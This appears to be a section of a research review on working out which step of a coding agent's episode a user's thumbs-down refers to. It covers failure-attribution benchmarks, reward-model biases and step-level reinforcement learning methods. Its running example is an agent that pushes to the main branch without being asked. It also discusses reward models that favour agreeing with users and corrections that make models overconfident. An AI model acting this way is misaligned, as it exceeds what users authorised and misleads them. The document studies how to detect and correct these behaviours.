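| | Long summary | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested push | 18 | 2 |
| No unrequested push | 8 | 72 |

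If the log doesn't show whether the user requested a push, the learner can't use that feature. The rule "this user dislikes long summaries" still correctly predicts 90 of the 100 ratings. Only 2 of the 74 episodes with short summaries got a thumbs-down, so the learner predicts that complaints will fall to about 3% if the agent keeps every summary short. Instead, complaints stay at 20%, and the user gets less information about what the agent pushed.

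If the log does record unrequested pushes, ten episodes show that the summary isn't the problem: the two with a push and a short summary, and the eight with a long summary and no push. But if this user had rated only ten of the 100, picked at random, there would be a 33% chance that none of those ten was among them. (If the features had always occurred together, as in the four-episode table earlier, no number of ratings would help.)

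One more episode can separate the two explanations if it changes one feature and keeps the rest the same. The date-parsing job allows two ways to do this, one better than the other. The table shows how strongly each rating would favour one explanation, using the same chances of a thumbs-down as before (60% for a push the user minds, 10% for a long summary the user minds and 3% otherwise).

| Next episode | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
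|---|---|---|
| Push, two-line summary | 20 to 1 for the push | 2.4 to 1 for the summary |
| No push, 900-word summary | 3.3 to 1 for the summary | 1.1 to 1 for the push |

The first episode is much more informative but requires the agent to push again without being asked. The second is safe, but the agent would learn almost nothing from its most likely result, a thumbs-up. If the agent instead asks which of the two the user would prefer, a user who minds only the push should choose the second, and one who minds only the summary should choose the first.

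Pooling many users' ratings can introduce another confounder. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' objectives can affect both what they ask for and how they judge the result. For example, people who run shared repositories may request detailed summaries and also be strict about pushes. Their thumbs-downs over pushes would then also count against the summaries they had asked for. The paper recommends that researchers deliberately vary such factors when they collect preferences, because changes to the model can't fully solve the problem.

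### What planted causes can't settle

Simulations show that learners can fail even without careless raters. In Tien and colleagues' main test, the learner failed despite having tens of thousands of comparisons based on the true reward. Because the experimenters know the true reward, they can also detect failures that high accuracy on new comparisons would hide. With real users, such a failure might look like a successful update followed by unexplained complaints.

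The simulations can't show how often real users' feedback misleads a learner in this way, because experimenters choose strong correlations on purpose. In three of Chen and colleagues' tasks, 90% of the training environments had the misleading layout. A company can use its logs to count how often an agent's pushes come with long summaries, without any ratings, but it has to ask people which of the two bothers them.

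Simulated raters are also too simple. They make errors at random or according to a short formula, whereas a real user may compare the agent with last week's version or give most weight to the final message. A remedy that works with simulated raters still needs testing on people, though one that fails in simulation probably won't work in practice either.

### Showing the learner what matters

Some newer methods collect extra evidence about what the person paid attention to. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, their method penalizes the network when the parts of the image that activate it most differ from where the person looked. The trained network doesn't need an eye tracker.

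On games with the previous action printed on the screen, this raised scores an average of 27.1% over plain copying. The gain was 13.0% on the unaltered games and about 8% in the driving simulator. In two games, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the recordings. It isn't designed to prevent the copycat problem, because gaze shows where the person looked but not which moment mattered.

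For a coding agent, the closest equivalent is the log suggested earlier, of which files and messages the user opened. This log is weaker evidence than gaze during a game, because people also look at things they like. A user who spends two minutes on the code changes may be upset about the rename or may just be checking the fix.

People can also point out what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl, and fail when someone removes the bowl. In the paper's method, the person attaches physical markers to the objects that matter and says things like "pick up the cup", and the robot learns to ignore the rest. In a user study, robots trained this way performed better than others given the same total teaching time, including the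 time spent on markers and explanations.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each preference. Their simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes, but in each training task the larger cube always has the same colour. The method represents an episode as a list of numbers φ and the reason, "the cube is larger", as another list ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

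φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Training requires φ∥ to explain the preference and, in the stricter version, φ⊥ to contribute equally to both episodes' scores. φ⊥ can still hold information about the task, but it can't account for the choice.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. On a picking task with camera images, a reward model trained without reasons chose the right episode only 16.7% of the time, because it mostly followed the colour. The stricter version reached 70.7% with two training tasks and 96.0% with four. Some of the improvement came from the extra tasks, in which the larger cube sometimes had the other colour, but a model trained on the same four tasks without reasons reached only 53.3%.

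In a version without images, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 82.0% with reasons for every preference, and to 78.3% with reasons for only a quarter of them. When the learner used the reasons only as an additional prediction task, accuracy reached 62.0%. So if some users added a few words to their thumbs-downs, those comments might also help interpret ratings without comments. But a program wrote the reasons in this experiment, and they were always true. A user who writes "too much stuff" could mean the summary or the extra code changes.

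Robotics researchers still don't have a general solution. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that the problem "remains a standing hazard of imitation learning", whether people call it causal confusion or covariate shift. Each known case has needed its own fix or expensive consultation with an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

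In their own case, a person takes over when a robot goes wrong, and a small network learns the difference between the person's action and the robot's intended one, so that it can add this difference next time. If the network is also given the intended action, it can cancel that action, and then has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time without corrections and 95.0% with them, but only 40.0% when the network was also given the intended action. A badly designed learner can therefore do worse with good corrections than it would by ignoring them.

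### Spurious features in reward models for language

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and use it to score new answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how such models respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to have more of it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The original answers were also rewritten, so that the effects of rewriting itself would largely cancel out. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

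The reward models and some older language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with it on over 50%. On average, people tended slightly to reject answers with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). The training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time.

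Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. This lowered the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. The result supports using contrasting examples, although most of the disagreement remained.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested significantly favoured agreement with the user, though the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest. A model with this bias could penalize an agent for reporting that the old parser had stored wrong dates. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also deals with biases related to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. The direction of a bias can vary. Reward models often favour long answers, but in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward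 models gave lower scores to longer answers to mathematics problems.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) checks for length bias by comparing a model's scores for two rewrites of an answer that have the same content but different lengths. Correcting the bias can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its answers. The answers became shorter but also overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred in training without the penalty.

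Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The shift appears only in the answers the model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. They recommend checking the new answers for changes in several features, including ones the correction didn't target. After teaching an agent to write shorter summaries, a developer should therefore check new episodes for unrequested pushes, and for summaries that leave out bad news or sound more certain than they should.

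## Benchmarks: can a model find the step that went wrong?

A developer whose agent has failed a task may have to read a hundred steps to find out why. Several research groups have built benchmarks to test whether a language model can do this instead. They call the task *failure attribution*: given the log of a failed episode, the model must name the decisive error step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, define it by whether correcting it would rescue the task:

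t* = min { t : step t is wrong, and correcting it turns failure into success }.

In one of their examples, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The team retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. The decisive error is the oversight at step 16, which led to the wrong answer three steps later.

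### Who&When

Most of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 184 failed episodes from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on research questions and web tasks. Human annotators labelled the decisive error step in each episode and the agent responsible for it.

A program assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the episodes, known as the algorithm-generated subset. The other 58, the hand-crafted subset, come from a team that people designed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hand-crafted episodes average 52 steps and run to as many as 130, whereas no algorithm-generated episode has more than ten.

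The main measure is exact-step accuracy, the share of episodes in which the model names the labelled step. For agent accuracy, the model only has to name the right agent. Some studies also count a guess within a few steps of the label as correct.

The benchmark came with three basic ways to prompt a model. In *All-at-Once*, the model receives the whole log and picks the step with the decisive error. In *Step-by-Step*, it receives the log one step at a time and decides each time whether that step was the decisive error. In *Binary Search*, it picks the half of the log that contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. Deng and colleagues tried all three with the language model GLM-5.2, and exact-step accuracy was 17.9% for All-at-Once, 27.2% for Step-by-Step and 31.5% for Binary Search.

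### How accuracy has moved

Rafi and colleagues published their method, FALAT, in June 2026. Its best results were 46.0% on algorithm-generated episodes and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones, each with a different model. The best single model without such a method, Claude Sonnet 4, had reached 38.8% and 18.9%. Three papers from October 2026 report higher figures. In one of them, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models directly. The last column of the table is an average of the two subsets weighted by size, except in the final row, where Deng and colleagues report only the combined figure.

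| Study | Method and model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, prompted directly | 38.8% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
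| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | | | 52.7% |

The best current method therefore finds the labelled step in about half of the episodes. The ranking of the other methods is uncertain because some studies tested on only part of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues report percentages consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 episodes, so the 39.3% for Opus 4.8 would be 11 of 28 episodes, and the 35.7% for Opus 5 would be 10.

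Results since June cast doubt on Rafi and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models alone would not solve the problem, and on Zheng and colleagues' view that larger models bring no clear benefit. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra beats every version of FALAT. On hand-crafted episodes, the five large commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tried scored 25% to 39%, while seven small open models scored 0% to 11%. Newer models may well do better still.

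Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from July 2026 with 12,326 failed episodes. Its makers replay the beginning of a successful episode exactly, inject an error and let the agents continue. On 300 of its text episodes, Deng and colleagues' DeFA found the injected error 80.3% of the time with GLM-5.2, and All-at-Once found it 69.7% of the time. These failures are probably easier to diagnose because everything before the injected error comes from a run that succeeded, whereas a natural failure may contain several earlier mistakes, some of them harmless.

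*Who&When Pro* also tests whether a model can identify the kind of error. *ReCast* (2026) lists 18 kinds, including failures of planning, perception and checking. DeFA identified the right kind in 41.0% of episodes, about half as often as it found the right step. This gap matters for interpreting a thumbs-down, which requires identifying the feature the user objected to as well as the step.

### Searching back through the log

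An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. Agents, as the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, can fail silently, and the effects of a bad decision may show up many steps later. By then the agent may be acting quite sensibly on false information. FALAT tries to separate the source of an error from the steps that pass it on:

1. **Set expectations.** The model writes down what a proper solution should involve, based on the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. It does this without the intermediate steps, so that the agents' flawed reasoning can't shape the expectations.
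2. **List suspects.** It summarizes the log in short stretches and lists steps that depart from the expectations, or whose reasoning, action and result don't match.
3. **Link them.** For each pair of suspects, it decides whether the later step builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, has nothing to do with it or introduces a new error. It drops errors that a later step corrected and results that nobody used.
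4. **Imagine the repair.** For the three likeliest suspects, it judges whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer, and picks the earliest one that passes.
5. **Check the neighbours.** It compares this step with the two steps on either side and switches if one of them looks more decisive.

DeFA works in a similar way, but it reads one segment of a long log in full alongside summaries of all the others, so it can detect that step 90 used a number from step 12. It then draws a graph of how each suspected error spread. When Deng and colleagues removed the graph's links from the final decision but kept the same list of suspected errors, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The links evidently help the model choose from the list, but they can't help in the 16.8% of episodes where the list omits the labelled step.

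### Checking steps against rules

Another method, AgentRx, generates constraints and looks for steps that violate them. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes these constraints as coming from logs and tool specifications. AgentRx validates the violations, and a model uses them to choose the decisive step. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the method found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of Who&When episodes, depending on the model.

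This approach can help interpret ratings because a step can violate a rule even if the task succeeds. If the date-parsing repository had a written rule against direct pushes to the main branch, a checker could flag step 39. But it could also flag a push this user would have welcomed, and few repositories have a rule about the length of summaries.

### Learning without step labels

Labelling individual steps is expensive, but a company can collect thousands of episodes knowing only that they failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed SOAP to learn from such a collection. SOAP runs each failed episode through an open language model and records the model's internal activations for each step as a long list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed episode, so the main patterns in these numbers mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of these patterns and gives a high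 score to steps that match them poorly.

The highest score often goes to a late step, such as the last of several failed retries, when the real mistake was the wrong input that made them necessary. SOAP therefore passes some of the blame back:

new score of step i = S(i) + γ · B(i).

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention the model paid to step i while reading each of them, and γ sets how much blame moves back. In one episode, the original score peaked on the final message, which only repeated a wrong answer, and the new score peaked on the misreading four steps earlier. This adjustment raised accuracy on algorithm-generated episodes from 39.2% to 47.6%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the episodes to choose SOAP's settings, so the method still needs some labels.

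Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a score for each step by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of it:

A(s, a) = β · log [ π_trained(a | s) / π_earlier(a | s) ].

Here π is the probability that each version gives to action a in situation s, and β is a constant. Under idealized assumptions, the score exactly equals the advantage, which is the quantity MacGlashan and colleagues thought people express in their ratings. A low score marks a step that training made less likely. On Who&When, this score was nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically for failure attribution.

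Both kinds of score could easily miss the push. SOAP treats a push as an ordinary command that worked, and if the model's training mostly rewarded passing tests, that training may never have made unrequested pushes less likely.

To find out why small open models do so badly when prompted, Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the decisive step from a model's activations. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier was right on 47.6% of algorithm-generated episodes, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The model's own accuracy rose to 30.2% when they altered its activations to strengthen the link between the parts that locate the step and the parts that write the answer. They conclude that the models hold information about the error that doesn't show up in their answers. That may be true, but the classifier learned from labelled episodes and the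 prompted model didn't, so some of the difference could come from learning where annotators tend to place the error.

### Near misses and long episodes

A developer who knows roughly where to look has already saved a lot of reading, so several studies also report near misses. These are Deng and colleagues' results for GLM-5.2 on Who&When:

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
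|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

When any answer within three steps of the mistake counts as correct, the simplest prompt, All-at-Once, does almost as well as DeFA. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it does slightly better (72.8% against 69.0%). All-at-Once was off by exactly one step in 29% of episodes. Perhaps it tends to name the message next to the mistake, in which case its low exact score understates how well it diagnoses errors.

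The wide tolerance is also generous, because about two thirds of the episodes have at most ten steps. In a ten-step episode, always guessing step 5 would be within three steps of seven of the ten possible answers. Rafi and colleagues left the short episodes out of their calculation for this reason. On hand-crafted episodes, FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 scored 25.9% for the exact step, 37.9% within three steps and 53.4% within five.

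Locating the error to within three steps is useful for debugging a failure, but it may not be enough for interpreting a thumbs-down, because steps that close together can prompt unrelated complaints. For example, the push was step 39 and the summary was step 40.

Exact-step accuracy falls steeply in long episodes. DeFA found the labelled step in 45.8% of Who&When episodes with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130, the range that would include the date-parsing episode. It still beat every other method tested there. Newer benchmarks use longer episodes. Coding episodes in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) average 120 steps, and the median computer-use episode in *Fine-MFA* (2026) has 167. In 145 of the 270 *Fine-MFA* episodes, identifying the error requires the images as well as the text of the log.

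### How good are the labels?

The quality of a benchmark's labels limits how well a model can score. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed episodes, 44 of them from a coding agent. In the first round of labelling, experts' agreement was 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts then settled the uncertain cases together.

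Missing information accounts for some of the difficulty. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the cases can't be reliably attributed from such logs. On TraceElephant, restoring the missing information raised step accuracy from about 17% to 30%. Companies that run agents usually have the full logs, so they could get some of this benefit.

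Even with full logs, people can disagree for good reasons. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code, so they would blame different steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution* attributes the poor scores on earlier benchmarks mainly to allowing a single answer. The much higher scores on *Who&When Pro*, where an injected error leaves less room for argument, fit this explanation, although those episodes differ from Who&When's in other ways too.

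The definition of a decisive error also varies. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under the usual definition, the invention is the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues instead blame the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. A model's answer can therefore be correct under one definition but wrong under the other.

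Annotators seldom test whether their answer is right. For *TRAJDEBUG*, they judged from the log which correction would have rescued the task, without running the corrected version, and the paper describes this as normal practice. They also saw suggestions from language models first, which may have influenced them. *Who&When Pro* has better evidence that its labels are right. According to *ReCast*, the *Who&When Pro* benchmark keeps an injected error only if the result changes from success to failure, so each of its episodes has a successful counterpart without the error.

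Attribution methods can also run such tests. Chen and colleagues had a model propose candidate steps and then restart the agents from them to see what changed. This raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for a method that needs a working copy of the whole environment.

Sometimes none of the agent's steps caused the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* warns that a benchmark task can itself be defective, and that training on such failures as if the agent had caused them corrupts what the agent learns. On a software engineering benchmark, people agreed almost perfectly about whether the fault lay with the agent or the task (0.929, on a scale where 1 is perfect). After a thumbs-down, it would be similarly useful to ask first whether the agent was at fault, because the user may only be annoyed that the old parser stored wrong dates.

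### When the task succeeded

All of these results concern failed tasks. The date-parsing task succeeded, so the episode has no decisive error step, but a model might well name one anyway. The prompt that FALAT uses to set expectations labels the agent's final answer as wrong before the model looks at any steps.

We could replace the task result with the user's rating and look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the thumbs-down into a thumbs-up, but this works only when correcting one step is enough to change the rating. For the user who puts −8 on the push, removing it raises the total from −3 to +5. For the user who puts −2 on each of the rename, the package, the summary and the slowness, removing any one of them only raises the total to −1, which is still a thumbs-down.

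Rafi and colleagues' formal definition allows for such cases because its target is the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough. For this user, correcting any two of the rename, the package and the summary would be enough, so there are three equally good answers. Removing the slowness and correcting one of the others would also work, but the slowness isn't a step. Re-running the episode wouldn't settle the matter either, because a test can check the new code in seconds, but only the user knows whether the new episode would have earned a thumbs-up.

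A method that looks for the earliest cause of an error can also miss what the user objected to. Suppose the agent had written at step 13 that it would push to main once it had finished. The method might well pick step 13. That could help a developer fix the agent, but the user didn't object to the plan and may never have seen it.

The benchmark in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) covers unsafe actions, refusals and actions that serve the task, as well as failed tasks, so it could in principle include an unrequested push in a successful episode. But users don't object to every unsafe action, and they may object to a safe one, such as writing a 900-word summary.

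No public dataset appears to have users rate an agent's episode and then mark the step they disliked. The closest is probably the collection of rated search overviews, where people ticked their reasons for a low rating, but a search overview has no steps to mark. Nobody can therefore say how often a model that finds half of all decisive errors would find the reason for a thumbs-down.

A product could collect this evidence by asking some users to mark the step they objected to. These labels would avoid one problem that In and colleagues found, because only that user's opinion counts.

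## Training experiments: placing the penalty on the right step

Finding the step a user disliked helps only if the agent then behaves differently. Developers usually change an agent's behaviour with reinforcement learning, and most recent experiments start from a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and GRPO compares that reward with the others in the group. As Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, write it, the advantage of attempt i is

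Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / s,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token in the attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. All the tokens get the same Aᵢ, whatever they did.

### Uniform credit in the date-parsing task

Suppose the agent attempts the date-parsing task eight times, with a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The two attempts that include a push get a thumbs-down, and the other six get a thumbs-up. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is +0.58 for a good attempt and −1.73 for a bad one. In a bad attempt, all 40 steps get −1.73, including the edit that repaired the test. The penalty applies to each token, so longer steps receive a larger total penalty. If the push takes 30 tokens and the summary takes 1,200,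 the summary receives 40 times as much of the penalty as the push.

This does less harm than it seems to. If the agent repairs the test in the same way in all eight attempts, the advantages for that edit sum to 6 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. The push occurs only in the two bad attempts, so its sum is −3.46. GRPO therefore penalizes the push and not the edit, without any label showing which step was at fault. The cancellation is only approximate when the wording or the situation differs between attempts, and chance matters in small groups. For example, a harmless rename that appears in both bad attempts and two of the good ones gets −2.31. Such accidents should even out over many groups, unless renames tend to accompany pushes.

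A real user rates only one episode. The reward in a group of one equals the group's mean, so GRPO can't make this comparison. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% to 64% of groups were like this in its first runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulated home.

A uniform penalty on a long attempt discourages a lot of good work. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that in more than 60% of a model's failed solutions to hard mathematics problems, the first error came after the 50th step. The paper links uniform penalties to models becoming wordier or abandoning a line of reasoning too early, both of which other researchers have often seen after this kind of training.

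### Comparing attempts and removing steps

One way to assign credit more precisely is to find points where different attempts were in the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adds a comparison among actions taken from the same state. If two attempts reach a closed cabinet and the one that opens it succeeds, opening it gets extra credit.

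*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 83.3% for GRPO. On WebShop, where an agent has to buy a product that matches a written request, GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO (72.8% against 75.0%). GiGPO suits coding agents less well, because two attempts rarely reach exactly the same state of the files and the conversation.

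Another approach is to remove a step and see whether the task still succeeds. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, do this for successful attempts:

1. Take the next step, and find any later steps that become impossible without it.
2. Replay the attempt without those steps, and without any already marked redundant.
3. If the task still succeeds, mark the removed steps redundant. If it fails, mark the step necessary.

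Suppose an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The detour is pointless, but removing only the return trip makes the task fail. Checking steps from first to last solves this, because once the trip to the bathroom is removed, the return trip can be removed too. Training then lowers the reward in proportion to the share of redundant steps and gives necessary steps a bonus. Failed attempts have no success to preserve, so Wen and colleagues train a second model on the labels and use its predictions for those attempts.

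If the repaired test is the measure of success in the date-parsing episode, this procedure would probably mark the rename and the push as redundant, and the package too if the test passes without it. This gives a useful shortlist of actions the user hadn't asked for, but it doesn't show which of them the user minded.

Replays can mislead as well. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that an agent's choices are partly random, so changing one step also means resampling the random steps after it. A better result may then come from a luckier later choice instead of the change itself. Removing one step at a time can also misassign blame when steps interact. If a user objects only to a push that contains an unvetted package, removing either the push or the package fixes the problem, so each appears fully to blame. The paper handles interactions with Shapley values, which average a step's effect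 over the orders in which the steps could be added. In this example, the push and the package would each get half the blame.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids replaying the early steps. It saves the whole disk and the agent's conversation after every turn, so it can return to any point in an attempt and continue differently from there. The same model reads the test results of a failed attempt and chooses where to resume. It has to choose a point from which the attempt can still be saved, which need not be where the first mistake happened. In training, each group consists of two attempts from scratch and three branches from each. On average over three sets of long coding tasks, a model trained this way scored 13.9 points higher than one trained with standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time.

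This kind of branching could also give a user two versions of an episode, made in a copy of the repository, that differ only in the push. A log of past episodes is a poor substitute because it may omit something relevant, such as a colleague's spoken request for the push. Zhang proves that the recorded text, actions and rewards may then not be enough to tell even whether a step's effect was positive or negative.

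### Rubrics that point to steps

A rubric is a list of criteria for good work, each of which a judge model can mark as passed or failed. Gandhi and colleagues use rubrics to train agents without checking whether the task succeeded. For each task, a judge model writes criteria based on the instructions and on what went wrong in the agent's attempts. It then marks each attempt against the criteria and names the steps responsible for each verdict. An attempt that passes p criteria and fails f gets the reward (p − f)/(p + f), from which GRPO calculates the advantage Aᵢ as usual.

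Their method, DRACO, then redistributes the advantage. The quality Qⱼ of step j is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it, and a step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. In a good attempt the weight wⱼ of a step is Qⱼ, and in a bad one it is 1 − Qⱼ. Each token in step j gets

aⱼ = Aᵢ · N·wⱼ / (nⱼ · Σw),

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step, N is the number in all steps and Σw is the sum of the weights. The total push on the attempt stays the same as in GRPO. Dividing by nⱼ means that a 900-word summary no longer attracts a larger share of the penalty just because it is long.

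Suppose that in the date-parsing episode the judge cites the test repair at step 12 as good and the rename, the package, the push and the summary as bad. The average quality of the five cited steps is 0.2. Step 12 gets no penalty, each of the four faulty steps gets 3.1% of the total, and each of the 35 uncited steps gets 2.5%, the same as in an even split over 40 steps. Most of the penalty therefore still falls on the uncited steps. If the judge had instead cited ten steps as good and only the push as bad, the push would have received 27.5%. So how much of the penalty DRACO puts on a faulty step depends a lot on how many good steps the judge cites.

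Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Its success rate on normal test tasks rose from 69.4% to 85.3%. GRPO trained on the real test results reached 80.0%. To see what step credit contributed, they also trained versions without it, and versions with one fixed rubric for all tasks:

| Rubric | Step credit | Normal tasks, average success | Challenge tasks, success in all three tries |
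|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| Fixed | yes | 81.9% | 41.9% |
| Written for each task | no | 82.1% | 42.5% |
| Written for each task | yes | 85.3% | 43.9% |

Step credit helped when the rubric was specific. With the fixed rubric, it added little on normal tasks and made the agent less reliable on the challenge tasks, where the simplest version did best. General criteria probably give a judge little reason to pick one step over another. The differences are fairly small, and the repeated tests used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

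TRCA, Zhang and colleagues' method, scores steps using rubrics that a language model writes once for each type of task, before training starts. A step is rewarded for revealing relevant information or completing something the task requires, and penalized for being invalid. The first step that meets a criterion gets an extra reward, so the agent can't collect credit by repeating itself. The method suits early training, when nearly every attempt fails. In a sample of attempts by a small untrained model, 96.5% failed, yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts showed something useful, such as a valid operation or measurable progress. With the 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA reached 94.5% on ALFWorld and 83.8% on WebShop, ahead of GRPO and GiGPO.

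TRCA's criteria would be little help with the push, because it was a valid command that ran successfully. DRACO's judge sees the episode itself, so it could write a criterion about unrequested pushes, but it could just as easily write one about something this user doesn't care about.

### The model's own diagnosis

In FAULT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, the agent diagnoses its own failures. First, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads early attempts and records each error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejected the 4.6% of records whose quotation didn't appear in the step. The agent's model learns to write diagnoses in this format, then diagnoses its own attempts. These diagnoses get no reward or penalty, so the model has no direct incentive to report fewer errors.

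A diagnosis doesn't show how much an error matters. FAULT estimates this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Types of error that occur more often in failures get a price of up to 1, and types that don't get a price of 0. The penalty on step t is

δₜ = P · hₜ / Σh,

where hₜ is the total price of the errors at that step and P is the penalty for the whole attempt. P has an upper limit, so that a clumsy success still scores higher than a failure. If a step with a price of 1 and another with a price of 0.5 are the only faults, they get two thirds and one third of P.

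With a 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT reached 91.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO. All three started from the same model, which had already learned to write diagnoses. On questions that an agent answers in at most four search steps, FAULT did slightly worse than both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that assigning credit more finely helps mainly in long episodes, because in short ones the final reward already comes close to the mistake.

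The researchers also checked where the penalty went by having a separate judge model mark the decisive error step in each of 300 failed attempts. FAULT's most penalized step matched the judge's choice in 82 attempts (27%), compared with 21 (7%) for GiGPO. This measures agreement between two models, with no human labels. Before the reinforcement learning began, the agent's diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of the stronger model's answer only 48% of the time, short of the researchers' target of 60%. That isn't surprising, given how hard this task is for language models in the benchmarks.

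FAULT would handle the push poorly for a different reason. It bases the penalty for each error on task outcomes, and an unrequested push doesn't make a test fail. Even if the diagnosis found the push every time, the penalty would stay close to zero. Basing penalties on user ratings would fix that, but the calculation needs several attempts at the same task, some liked and some disliked.

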